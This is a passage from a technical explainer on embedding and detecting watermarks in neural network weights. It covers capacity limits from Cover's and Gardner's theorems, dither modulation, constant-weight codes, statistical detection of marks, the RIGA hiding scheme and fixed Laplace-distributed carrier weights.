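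A thief can avoid copying the marked weights by training a new network to imitate the marked network's answers. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues tried this in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an extended version of the 2017 work. They misread 54% of the message bits in the new network, which is no better than guessing. They argued that the attack matters little in practice because the thief needs data very similar to the original training data.

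### How many bits the signs can hold

In the extended version, Nagai and colleagues read 1,024 bits without an error using 576 averages (M = 576). Errors appeared only at 2,048 bits, where 28% of the bits were wrong. These results contradict the advice, given by Uchida and colleagues and repeated in the extended version, that the payload should be smaller than M because the problem is otherwise overdetermined.

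The owner reads only the sign of each sum, which is a much looser condition than an equation. The advice would be correct if every sum had to hit an exact value, say +5 or −5, because that would give T linear equations in M unknowns, which have a solution for every choice of targets only if T is at most M.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) worked out how much looser the limit is, and Cover published the theorem in a journal in 1965. The weight vector w is a point in a space of M dimensions. Each row of the key defines a flat boundary through the origin, and the corresponding bit is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Together the T boundaries cut the space into regions, each corresponding to one message, and the owner can store only messages that have a region.

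With M = 2, the boundaries are lines through a point, and T lines make 2T regions. Two lines make four regions, one for each 2-bit message. Three lines make six regions, but there are eight 3-bit messages. Four lines make eight regions for sixteen 4-bit messages, so half of the messages fit.

In general, let C(T, M) be the number of regions. A new boundary is itself a space of M − 1 dimensions, and the older boundaries cut it into C(T, M − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

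C(T + 1, M) = C(T, M) + C(T, M − 1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof along these lines and solves the recursion. Dividing the result by the 2^T possible messages gives the share that fit:

P = [B(T−1, 0) + B(T−1, 1) + … + B(T−1, M−1)] / 2^(T−1),

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This is also the probability of getting at most M − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When T = 2M, there are 2M − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the probability is exactly one half. For large M the change is abrupt. With 576 averages, 99.9% of messages fit at 1,050 bits and about 0.1% at 1,260.

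Li and colleagues happened to test Uchida's rule above and below this limit. The table shows the share of messages that fit, calculated from Cover's formula, alongside the error rates they measured.

| Network | Averages M | Payload T | Messages that fit | Bits misread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide residual network | 576 | 1,024 | 99.997% | 0% |
| | 576 | 1,200 | 8% | 15.7% |
| | 1,152 | 2,048 | almost all | 0% |
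| | 1,152 | 2,400 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | 2,304 | 4,096 | almost all | 0% |
| | 2,304 | 4,800 | 0.3% | 11.9% |
| ResNet50 | 576 | 1,000 | 99.9999% | 12.9% |
| ResNet34 | 576 | 1,024 | 99.997% | 13.1% |

In the wide residual network, errors appear just where Cover's formula predicts. In the last two rows, by contrast, training did not find a list of 576 numbers with the right signs, although one almost certainly existed.

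### Why the usable payload is much smaller

Cover's limit assumes that w is free to take any value, but a real layer's weights must also serve the network's task. Cover proved that if other requirements fix k independent combinations of the unknowns, the same count applies with M − k in place of M. Each combination of averages that the task fixes therefore lowers the limit by roughly two bits. The wide residual network seems to have lost very little capacity this way. Each average summarises 64 weights, so the individual filters can still vary a great deal while the average stays where the owner wants it.

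Safety margins cost more. At the limit many sums lie very close to zero, and the slightest change can flip their bits. The British physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the theory in 1988 to sums that must clear zero by a set distance. Let κ be that distance, measured in units of the typical size of a sum when w and the key row are unrelated. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) derives her result for large M:

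T/M = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, for t from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the standard bell curve. With κ = 0 this gives Cover's value of 2. The table applies the formula to 576 averages. Its last column assumes that later training adds a random change half as long as w itself (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares), and shows how often this flips a bit that starts exactly at the margin.

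| Margin κ | Bits per average | Bits in 576 averages | Chance of a flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1,152 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 554 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 299 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 115 | 0.003% |

For wide margins the payload falls roughly as 1/(1 + κ²), so doubling the margin removes about three quarters of the bits. With the 256 bits that Uchida and colleagues used, κ can be at most about 1.1. An owner can also widen every margin by making all the averages larger, but unusually large averages are easier to spot and may harm the model.

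The steepness of the sigmoid also affects how many bits fit. When Li and colleagues put 1,024 bits into 576 averages with Uchida's original sigmoid, they misread 7.3% of the bits. With a curve ten times as steep, they misread none. On the steeper curve, a sum of 0.76 gives the same loss as 7.6 did before, so the longer message could fit with smaller margins.

### Reading a bit from interleaved bands

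Under the sign rule, a sum that starts far on the wrong side must change a lot. Li and colleagues reduced the change needed with dither modulation, a technique that engineers had developed for marking images and sound. They place many targets along the number line, alternating between 0 and 1, and the owner moves the sum to a nearby target for the right bit. In this drawing, the number line is divided into bands 2 units wide, and the targets are their midpoints.

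```
Sum            -8    -6    -4    -2     0     2     4     6     8
                |-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|
Sign rule          0     0     0     0     1     1     1     1
Dither             1     0     1     0     1     0     1     0
```

A sum of −5 reads as 0 under both rules. To store a 1 with the sign rule, the owner has to raise the sum by 6, to 1, for a margin of 1 above zero. With dither modulation, moving it by 2, to −3 or −7, gives the same margin.

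The drawing also shows the weakness of using bands. Under the sign rule, training can make a bit safer by pushing its sum further from zero, but a sum in a band 2 units wide is never more than 1 unit from an edge. If later changes move the sum from −3 to −4.1, the bit reads as 0. A drift of 4 units would make it read as 1 again, so once the drift is larger than a few bands, the reading is no better than chance.

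To train such a mark, Li and colleagues kept Uchida's cross-entropy term and replaced the sigmoid with a wave:

θ(S) = e^(α sin βS) / (1 + e^(α sin βS)).

This is close to 1 where sin βS is positive and close to 0 where it is negative. The constant α sets how sharply the value changes between bands, and β sets how narrow the bands are. They chose 10 for both, which makes each band 0.314 wide and limits the margin to 0.157. In a test with 1,024 bits in 576 averages, 4.7% of the bits were wrong with wide bands (β = 1). About half were wrong with β at 30 or 50, probably because a single training step then moves a sum across several bands.

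The owner has to change the sums much less with bands than under the sign rule. The losses that Uchida and colleagues reported imply that sums in an unmarked network are typically about 2 in size, so a sum that gives the wrong bit under the sign rule is on average about 1.6 from zero. With bands 0.314 wide, such a sum is on average only about 0.08 from the nearest edge.

Payloads can grow because each sum now has many boundaries instead of one, and these divide the same M dimensions into many more regions. If each sum's range includes ten boundaries, a count like Cover's gives an upper limit of about 7.7 bits per average. Training does not get close to that. Dither modulation read every payload in the table above without an error, up to 2.08 bits per average, including those on which the sign rule failed. The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues reports longer messages. At 3.6 bits per average,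 5% of the bits were wrong in the smallest layer and 14% in the next one, and at 8.3 bits per average, 24% were wrong. The demonstrated limit is therefore between 2.1 and 3.6 bits per average, and the error-free payloads exceed Cover's limit for plain signs by only 4%.

Dither modulation's benefit to the network's performance is clearer for long messages. Li and colleagues spread 7,168 bits over three layers of the wide residual network, whose test error without a mark was 8.73%. The test error was 8.31% with dither modulation and 9.97% with the sign rule. At 8,400 bits, the sign rule produced errors in 13% of the bits read back, and dither modulation produced none.

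They concluded that these advantages came with almost no loss of robustness. After training for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10, they could still read every bit, even with 4,096 bits in 2,304 averages, which is good evidence that the message survives small random drift in the weights. Their pruning test is weaker evidence. Removing 30% of a layer's weights at random shrinks every average, and so every sum, by about 30%. A sum of 0.785, in the middle of a band for 1, would drop to 0.55, in a band for 0. Yet they removed up to 60% of the weights without misreading any of 256 bits, probably because so few bits in 2,304 averages left nearly all the sums in the two bands next to zero, where both rules read the same bit. The 4,096-bit message would have needed the outer bands, but for that message they removed only 10% of the weights, too little to move a sum of 0.785 out of its band.

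### Fixing the number of ones

Pruning removes small weights and leaves large ones unchanged. *Coded DNN Watermark* (Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022), from Minoru Kuribayashi's group at Okayama University, uses this to create a mark that pruning hardly affects. The mark stores symbols in the sizes of individual weights, ignoring their signs. A large weight means 1 and a small weight means 0, so a 0 is still read as 0 after pruning removes the weight.

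The ones remain vulnerable, so Yasui and colleagues use as few as they can. They encode the message with a constant-weight code, in which every codeword has the same number of ones. Four symbols with exactly two ones allow six patterns, enough for a 2-bit message. One version for 128 bits uses 722 symbols with exactly 20 ones, which is 5.6 carrier weights per bit. The encoder doesn't need a list of patterns. It treats the message as a number and, at each position in turn, counts the ways to place all the remaining ones in later positions. If the number is smaller than that count, it writes a 0. Otherwise it writes a 1 and subtracts the count from the number.

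During training, the owner keeps the carriers for 1 above a high threshold T₁ and the carriers for 0 below a low threshold T₀. To read the mark, the owner takes the 20 largest of the 722 carriers as ones and the rest as zeros. This blind decoding depends only on the ranking, so it still works if somebody scales all the weights up or down together.

The owner can set T₁ according to how much pruning the mark should withstand. If the weights are spread evenly between −U and U, pruning a share R of them removes every weight with magnitude below R × U, so T₁ must be at least R × U. Yasui and colleagues marked a new layer in VGG16, an image network they were adapting to recognise 17 kinds of flower. U was 0.02665 in that layer, and they chose T₁ = 0.026 and T₀ = 0.013, which should withstand pruning up to 97.6%. They tried ten random messages and recovered all of them after pruning 97% of the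 weights and none after pruning 98%. In a second network, ResNet50, they set T₁ = 0.010 and T₀ = 0.005, which put the limit at 92.6%, and the mark failed between 92% and 93%. Accuracy on the flowers hardly changed in either network.

People usually retrain a model after pruning it. Five further passes through the data did almost no damage to the messages in VGG16, but in ResNet50, retraining after 91% or 92% pruning destroyed between 60% and 90% of them, depending on the version of the code. Yasui and colleagues suspect that this layer of ResNet50 is more sensitive to retraining. The thresholds probably matter too, since the gap between them was 0.005 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in VGG16. In the 722-symbol code, a random drift of 0.001 per weight would lift at least one zero above a one in about a third of cases with the narrower gap, and almost never with the wider one. A single such swap destroys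 the message, because the code has no error correction and the new pattern stands for a different number.

In *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023) extended the method to convolutional layers. One version encodes a 256-bit message as 40 ones among 1,373 symbols. They set the weights that carry the message before training and hold them fixed while the other weights adapt.

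## Finding a mark by its statistics, and training a model to hide it

When Uchida and colleagues used a random key, the histogram of the marked layer looked almost unchanged, but an attacker can measure the weights more exactly. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) showed that the extra training term changes the distribution of the layer's weights as a direct result of how it writes the message. They used this change to detect the mark and estimate how many bits it held, then erased the mark by writing a second one over it.

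### How a message widens the spread of the weights

To change the secret sum for one bit, training adds a small multiple of that bit's key row to the layer's weights. The marked layer is therefore roughly the ordinary weights plus T random-looking patterns, one for each message bit. These patterns are unrelated to the ordinary weights and nearly unrelated to each other, so their variances add up. With the same training settings, doubling the message length doubles the added variance, which is why the spread of the weights reveals the message's length.

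Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, worked out the size of the effect for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This basic training algorithm moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If the key's rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the mark adds a variance of about

V = (λkμ/2)² × T/(FN),

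where λ is the strength of the mark's term in the loss, k the number of training steps, μ the learning rate, F the number of filters and N the number of weights in the layer.

They checked this on FFDNet, a network that removes noise from photographs. They fine-tuned a trained copy to put 256 bits into a layer with 96 filters and 82,944 weights. Afterwards the variance of the weights was 0.001192, close to the 0.001193 predicted by the full version of the formula. The same formula gives 0.001162 before marking, so the standard deviation rose 1.3%, from 0.0341 to 0.0345. An attacker who knew the starting variance and the training settings could solve the formula for T and get about 248 bits, close to the true length.

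The attacker usually knows neither. The spread varies from layer to layer for ordinary reasons, so a rise of 1.3% is easy to miss without an unmarked copy for comparison.

The averaging in Uchida's scheme offers a much sharper test. Because the owner reads averages over all the filters, training shifts the weights at any one position by the same amount in every filter. In the FFDNet layer these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.0056, which is small beside individual weights of 0.034. Averaging 96 independent filters would shrink the ordinary part to 0.034/√96, or 0.0035, but it leaves the shifts at full size. The averages would then have a standard deviation of 0.0066, nearly twice what the individual weights lead one to expect. (The filters of a real layer may be correlated, which also widens the averages, so an attacker would want to run the same calculation on other layers.)

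### Why Adam makes the mark conspicuous

Uchida and colleagues trained with SGD. Many people prefer Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight against the gradient by

μ × m/√v.

If the gradient stays at some value g, then m is g and √v is |g|, so Adam moves the weight by μ whether g is large or small. With a learning rate μ of 0.000001, if the mark's term gives one weight a gradient of 0.02 and another a gradient of 2, SGD moves the first by 0.00000002 and the second by 0.000002. Adam moves both by 0.000001.

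Under SGD, the weights move at different speeds set by their key entries, and the changes form a bell curve. Under Adam, the weights split into one group that moves up and one that moves down, all at nearly the same speed. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compare this to ants on a trail, which explains their title. In one run the mark took 32,140 steps, enough to move a weight by 0.0321 if every step goes the same way. The changes formed two spikes, at about −0.0312 and +0.0312. A typical weight in that layer is about 0.034, so the changes were large enough to give the histogram of the finished weights two peaks instead of one.

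A weaker mark term makes this less obvious, because more of the gradient then comes from the network's own task. The weight changes still have two spikes, but an attacker can see them only by subtracting the unmarked weights.

To put a number on the difference, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González used the KL divergence, which measures how easily one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of another:

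KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

P is the histogram of the marked weights and Q is a smooth curve fitted to the unmarked ones. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. One version widens or narrows Q to fit the marked weights as closely as possible. This represents an attacker who knows the usual shape of the distribution but not its spread. In this version, the divergence was 0.047 for SGD with a random key and 0.021 for SGD with a key whose rows are at right angles. It was 0.018 for the unmarked weights, because the curve does not fit them perfectly.

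Their remedy for Adam is to run it on mixed weights. At each step they multiply the weights and gradients by a secret orthonormal matrix, which mixes the values but preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Adam updates the mixed weights, and the inverse matrix turns them back into ordinary weights. Adam still moves each mixed weight by about the same amount. But each ordinary weight is a combination of thousands of mixed ones, so its change is a sum of many small steps with different signs, and such sums form a bell curve. A matrix for the whole layer would have almost 7 billion entries, so they split the layer into 12 blocks of 6,912 weights and use the same smaller matrix for every block.

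| Key | λ | KL with Adam | KL with Adam on rotated weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Random | 1 | 0.211 | 0.027 |
| Rows at right angles | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Rows at right angles | 10 | 0.471 | 0.023 |

The rotation barely affected performance. On one set of test photographs, FFDNet scored 32.13 decibels before marking and between 32.08 and 32.15 after marking with Adam, with or without the rotation. The rotation also sped up the marking in three of the four settings. In the last row of the table, Adam needed 57,230 steps to get every bit right without the rotation and 7,150 with it.

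Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González also measured how much the owner gains by keeping the marked layer secret. An attacker had to prune 82% of that layer's weights to make just 2% of the bits wrong. The network with the rotated mark scored about 25 decibels if the attacker knew which layer to prune, and below 18 if the attacker didn't know and had to prune every layer by that much. Both scores are poor for a denoiser, so pruning was a bad attack either way.

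A mark can be detectable even if each weight's divergence is small, because evidence accumulates over the weights. If each of 82,944 independent weights contributed 0.001, the total would be 83, which corresponds to odds of about 10³⁶ to one. To collect that evidence, the attacker would have to know exactly how unmarked weights are distributed. In practice, the attacker's uncertainty about that distribution protects the mark, but the attacker can reduce that uncertainty by studying many models.

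### Training a classifier to recognise marked models

In a follow-up, *Robust and Undetectable White-Box Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum based an attack on this idea. The attacker knows which marking scheme the owner uses but not the key. The attacker trains many small networks, called shadow models, marks half of them, and trains a classifier to tell marked from unmarked networks by their weights. The attacker then runs the classifier on the suspect model to predict whether it is marked.

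For each test, Wang and Kerschbaum trained 512 shadow models, 256 of them with a random 256-bit message in the second-to-last layer. They described each layer by the percentiles of its weights: the smallest weight, the value below which 1% of the weights lie, and so on up to the largest. Percentiles preserve the weights' distribution but not their order. The classifier was a small network with 512 hidden units. They tested it on 100 versions of LeNet, an early image network, trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

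The researchers varied what the attacker knew. In the easiest case, the shadow models had the same kind of architecture and the same training data as the targets. In the hardest, the attacker trained wide residual networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a classifier on those networks, and used it to detect marks in LeNets trained on digits. The attack worked better on Uchida's scheme than on DeepSigns, which reads its message from a layer's responses to secret inputs. Even against DeepSigns, the worst-case accuracy was above 75%, which is well above guessing but falls short of the claim that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked models whatever their architecture and training data.

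The training algorithm may have helped the attacker. Wang and Kerschbaum trained all these networks with RMSprop, which, like Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. RMSprop probably makes the weights move in step, as Adam does, so the classifier might do less well against marks trained in with SGD.

### Two extra networks in the training loop

Wang and Kerschbaum then used the attack as a defence, which they later named RIGA. The owner trains a detector alongside the model and penalises the model whenever the detector classifies its weights as marked. Another network, the decoder, replaces the table of secret multipliers and computes the message from the layer's weights.

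Let w be the marked layer's weights and u the same layer's weights in an unmarked model that the owner trained earlier. D is the probability that the detector assigns to weights being unmarked, and R is the decoder's output. The function d measures the distance between two messages. For bits it is the cross-entropy from Uchida's scheme, and for pictures it is the average squared error per pixel. The three networks have these goals:

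| Network | Goal in training |
| --- | --- |
| Model | minimise E₀ + λ₁ d(m, R(w)) − λ₂ log D(w) |
| Detector | maximise log D(u) + log(1 − D(w)) |
| Decoder | minimise d(m, R(w)) + d(r, R(u)) |

E₀ is the model's loss on its own task, m is the owner's message and r is a random message. Wang and Kerschbaum set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.1. If the detector gives the model a 10% chance of being unmarked, the last term adds 0.23 to the model's loss. At 50%, where the detector can only guess, it adds 0.07. (Their text describes D as the probability that a model is marked, but the formulas work only the other way round.)

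Each round of training has three steps:

1. Update the detector five times on the sorted weights of the model and of unmarked models.
2. Update the decoder once, so that it returns m for the model's current weights and random messages for unmarked ones.
3. Update the model once on all three of its terms.

The experiments used the Wasserstein loss instead of the detector's logarithmic loss. With this loss, the detector gives each set of weights a score and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked weights. This makes training the two networks against each other more stable.

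The decoder can read a message from weights in which the detector finds nothing unusual, because the two receive different inputs. The detector receives the weights sorted by size, while the decoder receives them in their original positions. Shuffling a layer's weights would not change the detector's input, so their arrangement has plenty of room for a message.

If the decoder were trained only on the marked weights, it could ignore its input and always return m, so it would report the owner's message in every model. The second part of its training objective prevents this. The owner assigns each unmarked model in the training set its own random message, and the decoder must learn to return that message instead of m.

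### What the secrecy test covered

Wang and Kerschbaum define secrecy as a game. Someone tosses a coin and hands the attacker either a marked or an unmarked model. The mark is undetectable if no attacker with feasible computing power can correctly identify which model they received noticeably more than half the time.

The RIGA paper tests its method against an attacker who has the exact architecture and training data of an MNIST network with a 256-bit mark. The attacker trained 512 marked and 512 unmarked copies, used them to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on 200 more. Without the detector's term in the marked networks' training loss, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time after ten passes through its training data. With the term included, accuracy fell to slightly above 50%, and a deeper, seven-layer classifier did no better. The paper attributes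 the small excess over 50% to the modest number of models and the closeness of the training examples. A classifier that guesses on 200 models will often score anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the test could have missed a small real advantage.

The drop from 99% to near 50% is strong evidence that RIGA hides the features this kind of classifier uses. But the model trained against a detector given only sorted weights, and the classifier in the attack was of the same general type and also ignored their order. An attacker could instead examine how weights relate to their neighbours or to the adjoining layers. The test on averages described earlier is an example, because it uses the way a mark shifts all the filters together. The definition covers every feasible attacker, so the failure of two classifiers doesn't establish that RIGA meets it. The secrecy test also covered only one small network and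 one payload. Later researchers have proved limits on detection for some other kinds of mark.

### How much of the message is in the weights?

Besides 256-bit strings, Wang and Kerschbaum used RIGA to embed a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels, which takes up 393,216 bits at three 8-bit colour values per pixel. In two of their three networks, the marked layer had 640 weights, which take up only 20,480 bits at 32 bits each, so the uncompressed logo was about 19 times the size of the layer.

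The picture must therefore be mostly in the decoder, because it cannot be in the marked model's weights. The decoder's last layer alone needs about 25 million weights to connect 512 hidden units to 49,152 colour values. Wang and Kerschbaum acknowledge that the higher capacity comes from the decoder's adjustable weights. But the owner keeps the decoder as part of the key, and a message stored in the key takes up no room in the model. For the logo, the marked weights need to hold little more than enough information to identify the model as marked.

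The pruning test suggests that something similar happens with short messages. In the MNIST network, Wang and Kerschbaum could still read the 256-bit message after pruning 99% of the marked layer's weights, which left six or seven of 640. The decoder seems to return most of the message even for a layer whose weights are almost all zero.

The binomial formula for chance matches holds only if the reading does not depend on the message. RIGA's decoder has learned the message, so its reading of an unmarked model may be biased towards it, which could lead to a false accusation. The random messages used in training work against this bias, but they cover only the unmarked models that the owner trained with. To find the actual rate of false matches, an owner would have to run the finished decoder on many other unmarked models.

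In one hard test, Wang and Kerschbaum trained two networks with the same architecture, data and settings, and embedded the same logo in each with a separate decoder. The first decoder produced only a very blurred picture from the second network, in which the logo was hard or impossible to recognise. This is reassuring for proof of ownership, but tracing a leak is a different problem because copies for different recipients usually start from the same finished model and differ only in their marks. A decoder would have to separate weights much more alike than those of two networks trained from scratch.

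Newer experiments on a different kind of mark show that a trained decoder can be biased towards the message. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) marks spiking neural networks, whose units build up charge and fire when it passes a threshold. The mark is a 32-bit message in the charges of chosen units, and it should appear only when the network receives a secret input. The bits were read in two ways, by comparing each charge with the unit's own threshold and by using a trained decoder. Both methods recovered every bit with the secret input. With unrelated inputs, agreement with the message was 51.6% for the threshold comparison, which is close to guessing, and 71.5% for the trained decoder.

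Riaño and colleagues tested marked networks without the secret input, not innocent models, but the size of the effect is still a concern. If a decoder matched 71.5% of the message bits in an innocent model, and the bits were independent, the model would pass a threshold of 96 matches out of 128 more than a fifth of the time.

### Accuracy and survival

The table shows how the three networks performed at their own tasks.

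| Network | No mark | 256-bit mark | Logo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, fully connected layer marked | 98.80% | 98.85% | 98.80% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, fully connected layer marked | 74.60% | 75.20% | 73.90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional layer marked | 79.00% | 82.20% | 81.45% |

RIGA did not visibly reduce accuracy here, and Wang and Kerschbaum think the extra terms even helped by preventing overfitting. But the margins of error on CIFAR-10 are about ±2 percentage points, so a one-point loss would not have been detectable. The networks were also weak, at 79% accuracy, while the wide residual network that Uchida and colleagues marked classified about 92% of the same photographs correctly. A weaker network has much more room to improve by accident.

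Wang and Kerschbaum mostly reported survival as the average cross-entropy between the message and the decoder's output. A single wrong bit out of 256 would add at least 0.0027 to this average, so any lower value means every bit was right.

After 200 more passes through MNIST, the loss on the 256-bit message was still zero to the precision they reported. They also retrained the network on CIFAR-10 and then on MNIST again, which restored its accuracy to 97.4%. The loss was again zero. By contrast, retraining on traffic signs had made the mark unreadable under Uchida's scheme, though in a different, larger network.

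The logo held up less well. Retraining on CIFAR-10 and back raised its average squared error from 0.00005 to 0.021. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 15% of the full range, which is enough to make the picture noisy but probably not to hide the logo.

They also let an attacker who knew the layer and the decoder's design, but not the decoder's weights, write a second mark into the same layer. After 100 passes of RIGA training with a new 256-bit message, the loss on the original message was below 0.00001 in all three networks. When the attacker used Uchida's scheme instead, the loss was at most 0.0005. The owner could therefore still read every bit in both cases.

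Pruning 99% of the marked layer left the short message intact in two of the networks. In the CIFAR-10 network with a fully connected marked layer, it caused a few errors in the message, and by then the network's accuracy had fallen below 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

These results look better than those for secret sums, but probably partly because the decoder is biased towards the message. A decoder that returns the right bits from a nearly empty layer will also return them after heavy retraining. Survival tests of a trained decoder therefore mean little unless its false-match rate on models that don't carry the mark is also measured.

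### Shadow models at the scale of a language model

The secrecy test used 1,224 trained networks. Training that many is feasible when the networks only recognize digits, but an attacker who has stolen a language model with seven billion weights will not train a thousand similar models from scratch.

Instead of training each model from the start, the attacker could download an openly released model, make many copies, and fine-tune a mark into half of them, which would take far less compute. Small shadow models might also be enough, since classifiers trained on one architecture and dataset worked on others in the tests against the older schemes. A language model also has dozens of layers of the same shape. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González point out that if the owner marks only one layer, an attacker can infer from the others what normal weights look like.

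RIGA also requires the owner to have a collection of finished, unmarked models, which are used to train the detector to recognise ordinary weights and the decoder to return random messages when given them. The owner of a small digit-recognition model can train as many of these as necessary. But a company with a large language model may have only one finished version, and earlier checkpoints from the same training run would resemble it too closely to stand in for independent models.

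## Fixing secret weights before training begins

A penalty term in the loss lets an owner encourage a stronger mark, but not set the size of any particular carrier weight. In *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) instead write the message into secretly chosen weights before training starts, freeze those weights, and train the rest. A 2024 revision added longer messages and another network.

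Tondi and colleagues observe that a network can learn to work around a few very large weights. An owner who did not care about secrecy could therefore store a long message in a handful of them. In principle one weight would be enough, but a real file allows at most 32 bits per weight, which is too few for a long message. Anyone who looked at the weights would notice the large ones, so Tondi and colleagues add secrecy to the usual trade-off between payload, robustness and low distortion.

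### Writing and reading the message

The key consists of a list of random positions in the network and a sequence of random numbers s₁, s₂, and so on, one for each position. Each message bit gets a block of S carriers, where S is the spreading factor. Let u be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The owner sets each carrier in the block to

wⱼ = u × sⱼ.

The owner reads the bit by adding up sⱼwⱼ over the block and taking the sign, as in the usual keyed sum. The multipliers now also set the carriers' sizes.

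Suppose a block has four carriers and the key entries are 0.03, −0.01, −0.05 and 0.02. The owner writes these four numbers into the network to encode a 1, or the same numbers with their signs reversed to encode a 0. The sum is 0.0009 + 0.0001 + 0.0025 + 0.0004 = 0.0039 for a 1, and −0.0039 for a 0.

In general the sum is u × (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_S²), which always has the right sign because squares are never negative. The carriers have no old values to add noise to the sum, and training does not move them, so every bit of any payload reads correctly in the finished network.

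The owner has to write the message before training, so each message needs its own training run. This is practical for a small image classifier, but a company cannot train a large language model 100 times to give 100 customers differently marked copies. For such a model, the method is better suited to proving ownership than to identifying who leaked a copy.

### Why large carriers survive retraining

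The recipient does not know which weights the owner froze, so further training moves them along with the rest. If it adds a change dⱼ to each carrier, the sum for a 1 becomes

(s₁² + … + s_S²) + (s₁d₁ + … + s_Sd_S).

The bit flips only if the second bracket is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. If the changes are random and independent with standard deviation τ, and the carriers have standard deviation σ, the first bracket is about √S × σ/τ times the standard deviation of the second. Doubling the size of the carriers therefore protects a bit as much as quadrupling their number. Tondi and colleagues rely on weights moving only slowly during training, so that many large carriers can preserve a bit through a limited amount of training.

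The same formula explains why pruning does so little harm. The terms in a block's sum are all positive for a 1 and all negative for a 0, so setting carriers to zero leaves the sign unchanged until every carrier in the block is gone. Pruning also removes the smallest weights first, and these contribute least to the sum. If the weights follow the distribution that Tondi and colleagues assume, the smallest 60% of the carriers supply only about 7% of the sum.

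In the tests, every bit was still readable after pruning 60% of the weights, and errors appeared only once pruning had made the network useless. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused no errors either, because it preserves their signs, but it ruined the networks. One network failed even at 8 bits. This fragility is unusual, probably because the formula always rounds down, which shifts all the weights in the same direction.

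### The least conspicuous shape for large carriers

Tondi and colleagues asked which distribution of carriers is hardest to tell from the ordinary weights if the owner insists on a certain average size. They assume that the ordinary weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

f(w) = (1/2λ) exp(−|w|/λ).

Here λ is the average absolute value of a weight. They prove that, among symmetric distributions with average absolute value γ, the one with the smallest KL divergence from f is another Laplace distribution, with γ in place of λ.

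The proof turns the problem into one about entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. For carriers with distribution g and entropy h(g), the divergence from f is

KL = −h(g) + log(2λ) + γ/λ.

The last two terms are the same for every g, because the owner has fixed the average size at γ. The best g is therefore the one with the most entropy. The divergence of any candidate g from the Laplace distribution with average size γ is −h(g) + log(2γ) + 1. Since a divergence is never negative, h(g) is at most log(2γ) + 1, and only the Laplace distribution reaches that limit.

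The owner therefore draws the key entries sⱼ from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetric, so reversing some of the signs to write the message does not change it. A factor C sets the strength. The owner measures the spread of the layer's ordinary weights in an unmarked network. At C = 1 the carriers have the same spread, and at C = 1.5 their spread is 1.5 times as large.

Tondi and colleagues used C = 1 in most of their tests. At that setting, carriers drawn from the same distribution as the ordinary weights are the best choice whatever that distribution is, so the theorem is not really needed. If a layer's weights do not quite follow a Laplace distribution, an owner who wants C = 1 could draw the carriers from the histogram of an unmarked network's weights.

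### Results on image networks

One task was to tell photographs of faces from images made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. Without a mark, the network, XceptionNet, was wrong 0.55% of the time. Tondi and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked versions for ten more passes on 70% of the training data. In a harder test, they retrained the marked versions to tell cats from horses. The table shows results for C = 1. Where it gives several percentages for the carriers, they are for different layers.

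| Payload | Spreading factor S | Carriers, as share of layer | Task error | Bits wrong after fine-tuning | Bits wrong after new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 1 | 2% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 3 | 6% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 256 | 12 | 22% | 1.3% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 18 | 25%, 17% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 6 | 33%, 22% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 12 | 66%, 44% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.8% |
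| 1,024 | 18 | 70%, 70%, 50%, 33% | 4.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2,048 | 6 | 47%, 47%, 33%, 22% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Without spreading, the new task made 43 of the 256 bits unreadable. The carriers follow a Laplace distribution, so half of them lie within half a standard deviation of zero. When one of these small carriers alone stores a bit, a modest change to the carrier is enough to flip the bit.

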